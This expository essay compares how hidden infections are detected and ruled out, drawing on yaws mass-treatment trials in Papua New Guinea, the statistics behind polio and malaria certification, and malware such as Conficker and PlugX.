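The study on Lihir lasted longer. In 2013 Mitjà and colleagues treated 13,490 of the island's 16,092 people, or 84%. Every six months for the next three and a half years, teams visited the schools and then went from house to house, treating everyone with a skin ulcer and their contacts.

| Months after mass treatment | People examined | Active yaws cases | Share of people examined |
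|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 13,490 | 238 (estimate) | 1.8% |
| 6 | 13,166 | 59 (estimate) | 0.4% |
| 12 | 13,204 | 19 | 0.14% |
| 18 | 15,977 | 17 | 0.11% |
| 24 | 11,792 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 30 | 14,935 | 31 | 0.21% |
| 36 | 14,765 | 36 | 0.24% |
| 42 | 13,601 | 51 | 0.4% |

By 42 months, the share of people with active yaws had risen to more than three times its lowest level, though it was still only about a fifth of what it had been at the start. If the team had stopped after 18 months, they would have missed this rise, and the strategy would have looked like a success.

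About 16% of the islanders had missed the mass treatment, but in each later survey, residents who had missed it and had not recently travelled made up 36 to 61% of new cases. If people who had missed treatment accounted for about half of all cases, their rate of yaws was roughly five times that of everyone else.

Mitjà and colleagues conclude that relapses of untreated latent infections were the main obstacle to elimination. This is an inference, because they had not tested the absentees' blood in 2013, but there is a good argument for it. Azithromycin cures yaws without giving lasting protection, so new infections should have been about as common among people who had taken it as among people who hadn't. The excess among the absentees suggests that many were already infected in 2013. But it could also mean that absentees came from families with more yaws, or that later searches missed them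 too.

Relapse can't explain all the cases. Another 27 to 53% of cases in each survey were in residents who had not travelled and had been present for the mass treatment. Some of them may not have been cured, but most had probably caught yaws again, perhaps from someone who had relapsed.

The bacteria's genomes also suggest that several missed infections survived. Beale, Noguera-Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Yaws re-emergence and bacterial drug resistance selection after mass administration of azithromycin*, sequenced 20 genomes from the island. Sixteen belonged to the strain that dominated after the mass treatment, and these fell into three lineages. The genome gains only about one mutation every four or five years, so lineages that differ by several mutations had probably separated well before 2013. The rebound therefore had at least three sources. One or more may have come from outside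 Lihir, because five of the 11 patients infected with the largest lineage had recently been away from the island.

### Resistance to azithromycin

The Lihir study also found the first known cases of yaws that azithromycin couldn't cure. An 11-year-old boy took a full dose at the 30-month survey, and his sore improved within two weeks. Six months later he had new skin growths, and the bacteria in them had a mutation that causes azithromycin resistance. A penicillin injection cured him. Four other boys, aged 9 to 14, had bacteria with the same mutation.

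Mitjà and colleagues thought all five patients lived in one village. Beale and colleagues later found that one lived 7 kilometres away and went to school with the first boy. They recovered nearly complete genomes from three of the five patients and found no differences between them, so resistance had probably arisen once and then spread between friends and relatives. They did not find the mutation in the first boy's pre-treatment sample, so either it appeared afterwards or he caught the resistant strain from somebody the team never tested.

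Five cases out of 208 after the mass treatment is a small share, but resistance could become common, as it has in syphilis, where 64 to 100% of strains in some developed countries are resistant. The mutation doesn't seem to weaken the bacteria, so resistant strains may persist even after people stop taking azithromycin. Penicillin still works against them, but a campaign that had to return to injections would lose the main advantage of the new strategy. According to WHO's *Yaws (Endemic treponematoses)*, health workers should give penicillin to anyone whose treatment seems to have failed and have the bacteria tested for resistance.

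### One mass round against three

If people who miss a single mass round are the main problem, further rounds should help. John, Beiras and colleagues (2022) tested this in 38 wards (groups of villages) with 56,676 residents on the mainland of New Ireland, the province that includes Lihir. The team randomly assigned 19 wards to the Morges strategy, with one mass round followed by targeted treatment after 6 and 12 months. The other 19 had three mass rounds, at the start and after 6 and 12 months.

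| Months after the first round | Active yaws with one mass round | Active yaws with three mass rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.46% | 0.43% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 18 | 0.16% | 0.04% |

The two groups did equally well for the first six months, when their treatment was the same. After that, yaws came back quickly in the wards given one mass round followed by targeted treatment. At 18 months those wards had 47 cases, while the wards given three mass rounds had 10. After adjustment for differences between wards, active yaws was about four times as common with one mass round as with three, with a plausible range of about two to nine times.

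Latent yaws differed less between the two groups. At 18 months, 6.5% of the children tested in the one-round wards had latent yaws, compared with 3.3% in the three-round wards. John and colleagues didn't measure latent yaws at the start, so we don't know how far it fell in either group. Children made up about 43% of the population, which implies roughly 850 latent infections among children in the one-round wards and 370 in the three-round wards. For every active case, there were therefore about 18 latent infections among children in the one-round wards and 37 in the three-round wards. Some of these children may already have been cured, but the number of active cases is still a poor guide to how much latent yaws remains after mass treatment.

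The three-round wards had better results but used more than twice as many doses of azithromycin, 59,852 compared with 24,848 in the other wards. John and colleagues estimate that it took about 500 extra doses to prevent each active case, and about 100 to prevent each latent infection in children.

Three of the ten remaining cases in the three-round wards were resistant to azithromycin, whereas the one-round wards had no resistant cases. This is a warning sign, but three cases are too few to show that extra rounds cause more resistance, especially if the patients had infected one another. The mutation differed from the one on Lihir, so resistance has probably arisen at least twice in the province.

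Three rounds did not eliminate yaws either. Coverage was 75% in the first round, 65% in the second, when a cyclone had blocked roads, and 86% in the third. People may also have brought yaws in from neighbouring wards. The team had hoped to see whether cases stayed low, but covid travel restrictions prevented surveys more than six months after the last round. On Lihir the rebound took about two years to become clear, so the trial may have ended too early to show how well three rounds work.

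### Why treating contacts misses so much

Marks and colleagues built a model to estimate how many rounds a campaign needs. In the model, people with active yaws infect others, then become latent, and may relapse. Treatment cures them, but they can catch yaws again. The researchers ran each combination of rounds and coverage 1,000 times and counted how often no active or latent infection remained at the end. The table lists combinations with at least an 80% chance of success when rounds are six months apart.

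| R0 | Share of people treated in each round | Total rounds, mass and targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 85% | 5 |
| 1.95 | 90% | 7 |
| 2.47 | 95% | 8 |

The answer depends heavily on R0, which the researchers had to estimate from limited data, mostly from the Pacific. (For the highest scenario, the paper gives R0 as 2.47 in one place and 3.32 in another.) With a year between rounds, no combination was good enough at the two higher R0 values. India's campaign fits the model fairly well. Marks and colleagues compare its seven years of searches to 14 rounds of targeted treatment at 75% coverage.

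The results in the table are also based on the assumption that targeted rounds reach latent infections as often as active ones. Marks and colleagues doubt this is realistic, since health workers can't see who has latent yaws. If targeted rounds reach only 65 to 70% of latent infections, a campaign with one mass round can still succeed at the two lower values of R0, but it needs 90 to 95% coverage in that round and five targeted rounds afterwards. At the highest value, none of the modelled strategies succeeds.

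Dyson and colleagues modelled households in the Solomon Islands and estimated that 65 to 100% of latent infections are in homes where nobody has active yaws. This is plausible because sores heal within months while latency can last for years, so the person who infected a child may have recovered long ago. A team that found every active case and treated everyone in those homes would therefore reach at most 35% of latent infections.

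The numbers from Lihir show how much this matters. Suppose an island has 2,000 latent infections and azithromycin cures 95% of the people who take it. The table ignores relapses and new infections between rounds.

| Plan | Latent infections left |
|---|---|
| Treat every active case and their household (best case) | about 1,300 |
| One mass round that reaches 84% | about 400 |
| Three mass rounds that each reach a random 84% | about 16 |
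| Three mass rounds that miss the same 16% every time | about 320 |

Extra rounds help mostly by reaching people who missed the earlier ones. If the same families are always away, or always refuse, the second and third rounds achieve very little. Holmes and colleagues simulated this problem in a population of about 20,000. With two mass rounds and two targeted rounds, yaws died out in 15% of simulations when each round missed people at random, but in only 2% when every round missed the same people.

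The household estimates may understate the reach of the Morges strategy, which also covers schoolmates and playmates. A wider group of contacts should include more latent infections. In the 2022 trial, health workers treated about 13 contacts for each person with a suspicious sore, but the two targeted rounds together gave out only enough doses for 9% of the population. Dyson and colleagues also discuss a model with broader treatment, in which one detected case leads health workers to treat 90% of a hamlet of around 100 people. In that model, it still usually took several targeted rounds to match one extra mass round.

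Holmes and colleagues estimate that one extra round of mass treatment has the same effect as four or five rounds of targeted treatment. In their model, mass treatment reduces yaws to a low level, and targeted treatment keeps it there until the last chains of transmission die out by chance. Chains die out this way more easily in a small, isolated population than in a large one.

Their most encouraging result came from supplementing the rounds with a volunteer who gives azithromycin each month to 5% of people with active yaws and their households. This raised the chance of elimination from 15% to 53%. No trial has tested this, but the result supports the view that the first campaign suffered when regular surveillance stopped.

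### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

WHO now advises two or three rounds of mass treatment in most places before switching to targeted treatment. It has moved the target date for eradication from 2020 to 2030.

The campaign is unlikely to meet the new date. An earlier proposal was to certify half of WHO's member states by 2023 and 70% by 2025, but India is still the only country that WHO has certified after eliminating yaws. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* lists 16 countries where yaws was endemic in 2024 and 82 countries and territories that once had it and whose status is unknown. For most of these 82, Dyson and colleagues cite an estimate that health authorities would probably report no cases unless they actively searched, even if there were some. Liberia and the Philippines turned out to have yaws after a long period without reports.

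Ten countries reported 152,164 suspected yaws cases in 2024. In 2023, Papua New Guinea alone reported 100,165, about 45% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 220,000. The fall is weak evidence that yaws is declining, because many real cases go unreported and most of these diagnoses are based on how a sore looks. In the 2022 trial, only 297 of 1,026 ulcers were yaws.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Papua New Guinea carried out a round of mass treatment in West New Britain, a province of 320,000 people, combining azithromycin with three drugs against other diseases. Xu and colleagues report that clinic visits for yaws fell by 41% relative to New Ireland, the comparison province, and stayed lower for at least six months. Visits for other skin diseases also fell by 30%, so some of the apparent fall in yaws may have been a fall in other sores mistaken for yaws.

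The round treated 54.8% of people with azithromycin, far below WHO's target of 90%. At that coverage, almost half the latent infections would remain, and the Lihir results suggest a rebound is likely without further rounds. Xu and colleagues also pooled earlier studies and ranked three rounds as the most effective option. But their estimates for one and three rounds overlap, and the evidence for three comes only from the New Ireland trial.

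The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) requires three consecutive years without a new locally acquired case before a country counts as having eliminated yaws. By that standard, every country that still has yaws would have to have its last such case by the end of 2027 to meet the 2030 target.

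## How long without a case before an infection can be called gone

Polio and malaria certification requires at least three years without a locally acquired case, the same period that PAHO sets for yaws. But three years without a case is much stronger evidence that polio is gone than that yaws is, because people usually shed poliovirus for a few weeks, while the yaws bacterium can lie dormant for ten years. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the infection would be to go undetected for that long if it were still present.

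### Reasoning from silence

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this exact. Let p be the probability that transmission had already stopped when the quiet period began. Let s(t) be the probability that continuing transmission would go undetected for t months. If transmission has stopped and nobody brings the infection back, no cases will appear, so

probability that transmission has stopped = p / (p + (1 − p) × s(t)).

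Suppose that after the last reported case of type 1 polio in a region, officials think there is an even chance that transmission has stopped. Suppose also that if it continues, the virus infects 100 fully susceptible people a month and paralyses 1 in 200 of them, and health workers find every case of paralysis. If transmission continues, the chance of a month without a case is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and the chance of six such months in a row is 0.995^600, or about 5%. After six months without a case, the probability that transmission has stopped is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%.

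The table gives this probability for three situations, each starting from an even chance.

| Months without a case | 100 infections a month | 20 infections a month | 100 infections a month, with a 1 in 5 chance that nobody is looking where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 57% | 73% |
| 6 | 95% | 65% | 81% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 77% | 83% |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 92% | 83% |
| 36 | over 99.9% | 97% | 83% |

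Low-level transmission takes much longer to rule out because it rarely produces cases. In the last column, confidence never rises above 83%, however long officials wait. If the virus is in a place without surveillance, another year without reported cases is not evidence that it has gone.

The result also depends on the starting probability that the infection is gone. With 100 infections a month and a starting probability of 20% instead of 50%, six months without a case give 83% confidence instead of 95%. A longer wait can make up for a lower starting probability, but only where someone would notice a case.

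### Where polio's three-year rule came from

The number of new infections varies from month to month, and a chain of infection can die out by chance, so researchers simulate many outbreaks and check how often the virus is still present after a given time without a case. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, did this for a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralytic case, the chance that silent infections remained could be as high as 38%. That chance took more than three years to fall below 5%, and after five years it was between 0.1% and 1%.

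*Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019) traces the three-year rule to this simulation and related studies, including a statistical analysis of the Americas, where the last case from local wild virus occurred in Peru in 1991. In that analysis, the chance of undetected circulation was below 5% after four years without a case. GPEI's plan for 2004–2008 then required at least three years without a case detected by AFP surveillance. Reaching 95% confidence took slightly more than three years in the simulation and four in the statistical analysis, so the rule makes more sense as a minimum than as a guarantee of that confidence.

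The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2016) defines eradication as the end of all wild polioviruses, whether or not they cause disease. Certifying commissions therefore have to infer that the virus is gone largely from the absence of paralysis. Smith, Leke and colleagues describe the certification system, which is based on experience with smallpox. Experts independent of the campaign assess the evidence at national, regional and global level.

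### Why the wait differs between places

Eichner and Dietz assumed that everyone mixes evenly and that health workers find every paralysed patient. Kalkowska and colleagues instead based their 2015 model on conditions in real places. They ran 1,000 simulations for each place and calculated how long it would have to go without a detected case to give 95% confidence that the virus had stopped circulating.

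| Place and virus | Months needed if surveillance finds every paralytic case | Months needed with realistic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, wild type 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Northern India, wild type 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Israel, wild type 1 | 15 | 11, including sewage tests |
| Northwest Nigeria, vaccine-derived type 2 | 25 | 28 |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 3 | 34 | 45 |

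The wait required was shortest in Tajikistan, even though surveillance there was poor. In the model, health workers had only a 20% chance of detecting the first case and a 73% chance of detecting later ones. But the 2010 outbreak caused many cases in quick succession and prompted a rapid vaccination campaign, so transmission ended soon after the last case.

Type 3 poliovirus in northwest Nigeria took the longest to rule out, even though type 2 paralyses a smaller share of the people it infects. Vaccinators had missed part of the population there between 2010 and 2013, and in the simulations type 3 persisted for a long time without causing cases.

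Sewage tests can shorten the wait. For the New York outbreak of 2022, Kalkowska and colleagues estimate that good sewage sampling would give 95% confidence that the virus was gone 3 to 10 months after the last positive result. If officials relied on paralysis alone, the wait would be about four years. When the researchers modeled poorly vaccinated communities as isolated from everyone else, paralysis alone did not give 95% confidence within the five years simulated. Sampling sewage only from the well-vaccinated population was almost useless in that version, because the virus never reached its sewers.

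### Immunity just above or below the threshold

The virus circulates longest without paralysing anyone when the reproduction number, R, is close to 1. When R is well above 1, infections multiply and somebody is soon paralysed, and when it is well below 1, the virus disappears quickly.

Suppose a type 1 outbreak has 200 infections still to come before it dies out, so officials can expect about one more case of paralysis. If R is 0.5, about 200 people are infected now, and the number falls below one within 8 generations. If R is 0.95, only about ten people are infected now, but the decline takes about 46 generations, so the one expected case is spread over a period almost six times as long.

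A moderate improvement in vaccination can therefore make polio harder to detect without ending it. In the 2015 model, two nationwide rounds a year of a vaccine that included type 2 kept immunity in northwest Nigeria near the threshold. Cases were very far apart, and vaccine-derived type 2 never died out. With four rounds in 2015 instead of three, the case-free period needed for 95% confidence fell from 28 months to 19.

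### The dispute over small populations

War can cut a community off from vaccinators and surveillance teams. In *Silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, Vallejo, Keesling and colleagues (2017) simulated isolated communities of up to 10,000 people without vaccination. They found a 22% chance of at least three years between successive cases, even if health workers detected every case. A three-year waiting period would be much too short if it left officials with a 22% chance of wrongly declaring the virus gone.

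The following year, in *Corrigendum to "Silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations"*, Vallejo, Keesling and colleagues (2018) corrected the average age at first infection in their model from 3–5 years to 1.2–3.3 years. People catch a faster-spreading virus at a younger age, so the simulated virus had been spreading faster than the researchers intended.

Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018) then rebuilt the model in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*. Two of them wrote separate versions, and they ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, where the original team had run 1,000. The inputs that had given 22% now gave 12%. With R0 at 10, which they considered more realistic than the original 20, they got 5 to 6%. They could not explain the gap between 22% and 12%, which did not come from the extra simulations, so the original and rebuilt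 programs probably differ in some unidentified way.

They also argued that the original measure does not show how likely it is that the virus is still there after three years without a case, which is what officials want to know. Among simulations with at least two detected cases, it gives the share in which some gap between cases lasted three years or more.

Suppose polio spreads in 1,000 villages until it dies out in all of them. Every village has at least one case, 500 have two or more, and 60 of those 500 have one gap of at least three years between cases.

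- By the original measure, the chance of a three-year gap is 60 in 500, or 12%.
- As a share of all the villages, it is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.
- There are 1,060 quiet periods of at least three years: the 60 gaps, plus one in each village after its last case. Suppose the virus is still present three years after the last case in 20 villages, but dies out without paralysing anyone else. Then the chance that a village is still infected after three quiet years is 80 in 1,060, or about 7.5%.

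The last calculation follows Eichner and Dietz's approach. The 2018 replication used this approach with R0 at 10 and found that a community of 10,000 needed 3.3 to 3.4 years without a case for 95% confidence that the infection was gone. A community of 3,500 needed just over two years.

Even these figures may be too high. In the original model, infected people have the same chance of recovering each day, however long they have been infected, so 4% are still infectious after three months. When the 2018 team kept the average length of infection the same but made very long infections rarer, the wait for a population of 10,000 fell to about two and a half years.

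Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues later found that silent spread is hardest to rule out in populations of around 20,000, because smaller communities rarely keep the virus going for long and larger ones produce paralytic cases more often. By these estimates, poor surveillance is a much bigger problem than small size. The longest wait for 95% confidence that the virus is gone is about two and a half years if health workers find every case, but it can be up to nine years if they find only one in ten.

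*Evaluating the probability of silent circulation of polio in small populations* (Vallejo, 2019) revisits the question with a measure based on Eichner and Dietz's. Real communities are rarely completely isolated, and Vallejo's later *Effect of population partitioning* finds that dividing one population into loosely connected communities may make silent circulation more likely. Contact between communities can keep the virus alive by moving it from one to another, but it can also carry the virus to places with better surveillance. In the model by Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, infections often spilled over from a poorly vaccinated group into the general population, where health workers found them. The net effect probably depends on which groups are in contact with each other.

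A long gap between cases also doesn't prove that the virus stayed in the area. Martinez-Bakker, King and Rohani (2015), in *Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio*, reconstructed infections in the United States before vaccination. In one of their simulations of Wisconsin, the virus died out twice and soon returned from elsewhere. But they also found that chains of infection could last for more than three years without a reported case, according to Infection Control Today's *How to Wipe Out Polio and Prevent Its Re-Emergence* (2015).

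### Waning immunity

Koopman, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation*, suggest that waning gut immunity could keep polio circulating undetected where vaccination was inadequate for many years before it improved. By then, many adults can catch and spread the virus again without any risk of paralysis.

They simulated type 3 in a population of one million, with vaccination rising slowly for 20 years before a final increase. If this immunity faded quickly but only slightly, the results were much the same as with no fading. If it kept fading for many years, silent periods of more than three years became possible over a much wider range of vaccination levels. These long silent periods nearly always ended with another paralytic case, because vaccination had reduced the virus to a low level without eliminating it.

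The different patterns of fading immunity produced almost the same number of new infections among fully susceptible people, and so of paralytic cases, while the virus was declining. Officials couldn't tell from counts of paralysis which pattern they were facing. Koopman and colleagues recommend analysing paralysis and sewage data together, and vaccinating older age groups if the virus persists among people whose immunity has faded.

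The importance of these repeat infections is uncertain. In one study, people deliberately exposed to the virus shed it for an average of 4.6 days if they had received the oral vaccine and 20.4 days if they were unvaccinated. The vaccinated people also shed less than a thousandth as much virus. This suggests that vaccinated people contribute little to transmission, at least while their protection is fairly recent. The model also leaves out chance, so it can't show how often a small chain of infections would have died out by luck.

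### Kano and Borno

Events in Nigeria soon tested this kind of estimate. The country's last known case of wild polio at the time had occurred in the northern state of Kano on 24 July 2014. In October 2015, McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib estimated a 91% probability that the virus had gone from Kano, and they expected this to reach 99% after another year without a case (*A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, 2016).

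They simulated children under five in 1,322 towns and villages. In 8,113 of their 16,350 simulations, the virus lasted until the date of the last real case. They weighted each of these by the probability that its later infections would have paralysed nobody. A simulation with no further infections counted in full, while one with 600 counted for 5%. Simulations in which the virus had disappeared made up 91% of the total weight.

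The figure is less secure because the team shrank the simulated population, and population size affects how long the virus can persist and how long it can stay hidden. The model that best matched the pattern of past cases produced only about one paralytic case for every 1,200 infections. To restore the accepted ratio of 1 in 200, the team reduced the population to about 284,000 children, although Kano had 1.8 million children under five.

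McCarthy and colleagues described the 91% as an upper bound for Africa as a whole. The continent could be free of the virus only if Kano was, so its probability couldn't be higher than Kano's and could be much lower. For example, if 20 areas each have an independent 95% chance of being free of polio, the chance that all of them are is 36%.

In 2016 health workers found wild type 1 poliovirus in Borno, in northeastern Nigeria, in areas they previously couldn't reach because of violence. One paralysed patient had the virus, as did several healthy contacts. A second paralysed patient tested negative but had a contact who tested positive.

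In a note added that August, McCarthy and colleagues reported that the virus had been separated from its nearest known relative for about five years. The 2018 replication team instead reports that the probable parent lineage was last detected in 2013. Either way, the virus had been spreading unrecorded for years.

This doesn't show that the Kano estimate was wrong, because the virus was in a different Nigerian state. It casts more doubt on *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, which, according to Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, had put the probability of a polio-free Africa at 93% if no cases appeared by the end of 2015. A single surprise can't refute that estimate, which left a 7% chance that polio remained. But both calculations relied on good surveillance, and the Kano model also assumed frequent vaccination campaigns. Neither condition held in the inaccessible parts of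 Borno.

McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the surveillance there had probably failed, because in their model and others the virus was extremely unlikely to circulate for five years without paralysing anyone. Children had probably been paralysed but not tested. The last column of the first table shows this situation, in which waiting longer adds almost no confidence that the infection is gone.

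Wild type 3 poliovirus had also reappeared unexpectedly in Sudan and Chad in 2004, after no reported cases from 1997 to 2003. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues warn that a gap covering only tens of thousands of people can matter, and that national surveillance figures may not reveal it. WHO certified its African region free of wild poliovirus in August 2020, four years after the discovery in Borno.

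### When the infection can lie dormant

The calculations so far treat the infection as either spreading or gone. With yaws and vivax malaria, transmission can stop while people still carry dormant infections that could restart it. Since these people are expected to look healthy, a few years without a case are weak evidence that none remain.

Suppose each remaining latent yaws infection will relapse within the next ten years, with every date equally likely. If there are ten carriers, the chance that none relapses in the first three years is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If there is only one, the chance is 70%, and it is still 10% after nine years. Three years without a case is therefore good evidence that few carriers remain, but poor evidence that none do. Ruling out the last carrier from the absence of cases alone requires waiting longer than the longest latency, which is impossible in practice if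 latency can last for life.

The estimates for South East Asian strains of vivax imply that if 10,000 people were infected just before transmission stopped, and none were treated, about 230 could still relapse after a country had met the three-year requirement.

### Certification for four diseases

The main requirements reflect some of these differences, though the minimum waits hardly vary.

| Disease | Minimum time without a local case | How long an infection can stay hidden | Other evidence |
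|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 2 years | Under three weeks for 99% of patients | Searches for rashes, and for scars on young children |
| Polio | 3 years | Usually a few weeks, but years in rare patients | Good AFP surveillance, often with sewage tests |
| Malaria | 3 years | Often months with vivax, and sometimes years | Good surveillance and a programme to prevent its return |
| Yaws | 3 years | Ten years or more | Antibody surveys of children aged 1 to 5 |

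The smallpox rule was the most cautious relative to the infection it covered. At two weeks per generation, a surviving chain would have had to go through about 52 generations in two years without anyone reporting a case. Even if health workers had missed nine cases in ten, a chain with just one case per generation would have had only a 0.4% chance of staying hidden. But this calculation assumes that they missed cases independently, so it is little reassurance about a district that nobody was searching.

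For polio, the commissions have waited much longer than the minimum. The last natural case of wild type 2 occurred in 1999, and its eradication became official 16 years later. For type 3 the interval was about seven years. Waiting does harm, because the oral vaccine continues to paralyse some children for as long as countries use it. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues argue that officials should accept less certainty that the virus is gone if they are confident they could contain a resurgence without restarting the oral vaccine. Koopman and colleagues warn that countries could destroy their stocks of oral vaccine while the virus was still circulating, and so lose their best means of stopping it.

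A malaria relapse from an old infection doesn't count as new local transmission, so WHO can certify a country where some people still carry hypnozoites. This standard is reasonable for elimination, since the country has to keep watching for imported malaria anyway and can handle relapses the same way. It would not be enough for eradication, after which countries would expect to stop looking for cases.

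Because yaws can lie dormant, the yaws criteria include blood tests of young children. A four-year-old can't have caught yaws more than four years ago, so a positive result points to recent transmission, whereas an adult's antibodies may date from decades earlier. Surveys leave out babies under one, who may still have antibodies from their mothers. If 3,000 randomly chosen children all test negative, the true share with antibodies is probably below 1 in 1,000.

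Surveys of smallpox scars used the same reasoning. It doesn't work as well for polio, because vaccination also produces antibodies. Kalkowska and colleagues suggest, however, that blood surveys could become useful after countries stop using the oral vaccine.

Negative tests in young children show that yaws hasn't been spreading recently among families like theirs, but their grandparents could still have latent infections. India reported its last case of yaws in 2003, and WHO certified the country free of the disease in 2016. By then, any remaining latent infections would have ended if latency lasts at most ten years, but they could still have been present if it lasts for life.

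## Malware that lies dormant or runs unnoticed

Investigators tracking malware (malicious software) have one advantage that doctors lack, because many infected computers regularly contact a server that the attacker controls. If investigators take over the server's address, the infected machines contact them instead. Researchers have used this method to follow some infections for years, including on machines whose owners never noticed anything wrong. But it can't find copies that aren't running.

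### What gives an infection away

Owners are most likely to notice malware when it does damage. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and displays a demand for money, so its hidden phase ends as clearly as smallpox's did. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US government, notes that many people recognise malware because their computer slows down or advertisements appear for no reason. Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that appeared in 2008, used so little of a computer's capacity that users usually saw neither sign.

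Network administrators can look for other signs, such as an office computer trying to connect to thousands of unfamiliar machines. Contact with a server known to control malware is stronger evidence, since ordinary software has little reason to contact one. Antivirus programs can also compare the files on a disk with known malware.

Malware can cause damage, generate network traffic or contact a server only while it is running. A copy stored on a disk, backup or USB stick does none of these things, and neither does an infected machine that is switched off. A scan can still recognise the stored file, but only if the malware is already known and somebody connects the disk or stick.

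Malware that runs unnoticed resembles a subclinical infection, and a stored copy resembles a latent one. But hypnozoites eventually activate or die, whereas a file on a USB stick can stay dormant until somebody opens or deletes it. It can still become less dangerous over time as the machines it can infect go out of use. Conficker, for example, infects only versions of Windows from before Windows 7, so an old copy becomes harmless once nobody uses those versions.

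Some malware exists only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the computer erases it, even if the owner never knew it was there. But a restart doesn't fix the weakness that let the malware in, so the computer can be reinfected, just as people can catch yaws again after treatment with azithromycin.

Restarting a computer doesn't remove malware that saves itself to disk and runs at startup. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, wrote a tool that wiped Conficker from memory while the computer kept running. Organisations then reported that cleaned machines were infected again after a restart, so the group wrote a second tool to prevent infection.

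### Counting infections with a sinkhole

A botnet is a network of infected computers that one attacker controls. Its malware contains the address of a control server or a rule for working it out. Defenders can take over such an address and put their own server, called a sinkhole, there. The sinkhole records the time of each contact and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) it came from.

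Counting IP addresses can overstate or understate the number of infected computers. If 1,000 infected home computers each get a new address every day, they could appear in a month's records as 30,000 addresses, while 1,000 infected office computers that share one connection may appear as a single address.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of Conficker sinkhole records, using IP addresses to estimate how many machines were infected. German internet providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. The researchers instead counted addresses per hour, which missed machines that weren't connecting at the time but allowed fairer comparisons over time. They excluded India because its providers put many customers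 behind shared addresses.

Early counts of the Conficker worm varied widely. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reports 4.6 million addresses, though the researchers who counted them acknowledged that the figure could be too high or too low. eWEEK's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reports that another method found only 200,652 addresses in a day. That method covered only machines exchanging updates directly with one another, and a researcher at the company that used it still put the total in the millions.

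A sinkhole also misses any machine that is switched off, offline or behind a firewall that blocks the connection. The number of infected addresses in China dropped sharply in late 2010, but Asghari and colleagues found signs that many machines had moved to a newer kind of address that the sinkhole couldn't observe. A count can fall because investigators are no longer able to detect an infection, as happened with polio in Borno.

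### Conficker

Microsoft released a patch (a software update that fixes a weakness) on 23 October 2008. Conficker appeared four weeks later and infected computers that didn't have the patch. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

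Each machine infected with Conficker tried to reach 250 new internet domains a day, and the attacker needed to register only one of them to send instructions. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the list, so they could predict the next day's domains and register or block them first. They did this through the Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance that included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names.

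The work became much harder in 2009, when a new version began generating 50,000 domains a day across the domain systems of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. It blocked most of the domains, but small mistakes had already let the attacker update nearly a million machines. In April some of these machines began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software, and almost a million people bought it.

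The Rendon Group reports that a year after the Conficker worm appeared, 5 to 13 million computers, behind about six million IP addresses, had one of its first two versions. Members of the Conficker Working Group saw keeping the attacker from controlling the botnet as their greatest success, and not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure.

Blocking the domains stopped the attacker from sending new instructions, but the worm kept spreading. By Asghari's count, infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began. The worm had probably run out of machines it could easily infect. Infections then fell by about 37% a year in the median country, and by 23% to over 50% across countries.

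A decline of 37% a year halves the number of infected machines about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and at this rate it would take about another 30 years for the expected number to fall below one. That is a long extrapolation, and the rate could change as old computers break. But if a machine stays infected for two years, it has to infect only one other in that time for the worm to persist.

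Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their machines. These centres passed records of infected addresses to internet providers, which could identify the customers and warn them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. The comparison covered only a few centres, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Much of Germany's response to Conficker also took place before its centre opened.

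Providers may also have ignored the warnings because the attacker no longer controlled the worm. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon infected again. Still, both providers had relatively low peak infection rates, as did Finland, which had run a notification system since 2005. These examples suggest that persistent work can help, but the other advantages of a rich country with well-maintained computers could also explain the low rates.

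Machines infected with Conficker were still worth cleaning even though the worm was inactive. In six weeks at the end of 2014, a sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, recorded about 1.9 million IP addresses. About 15% of these were also among the 12 million in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses could inflate that figure, but comparing the records day by day still gave an overlap of 6%. Conficker had infected only a small share of internet connections, so the overlap was far larger than chance would explain. A machine that still had Conficker was probably poorly protected against other malware too.

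### The PlugX worm

PlugX lets an attacker control a computer remotely and steal files from it. The US Justice Department says that China's government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop one version. A variant from about 2020 spreads through USB sticks. An infected computer copies the malware to any stick plugged into it, and a person who later opens the stick on another computer can infect that computer too. This lets the variant reach computers with no internet connection.

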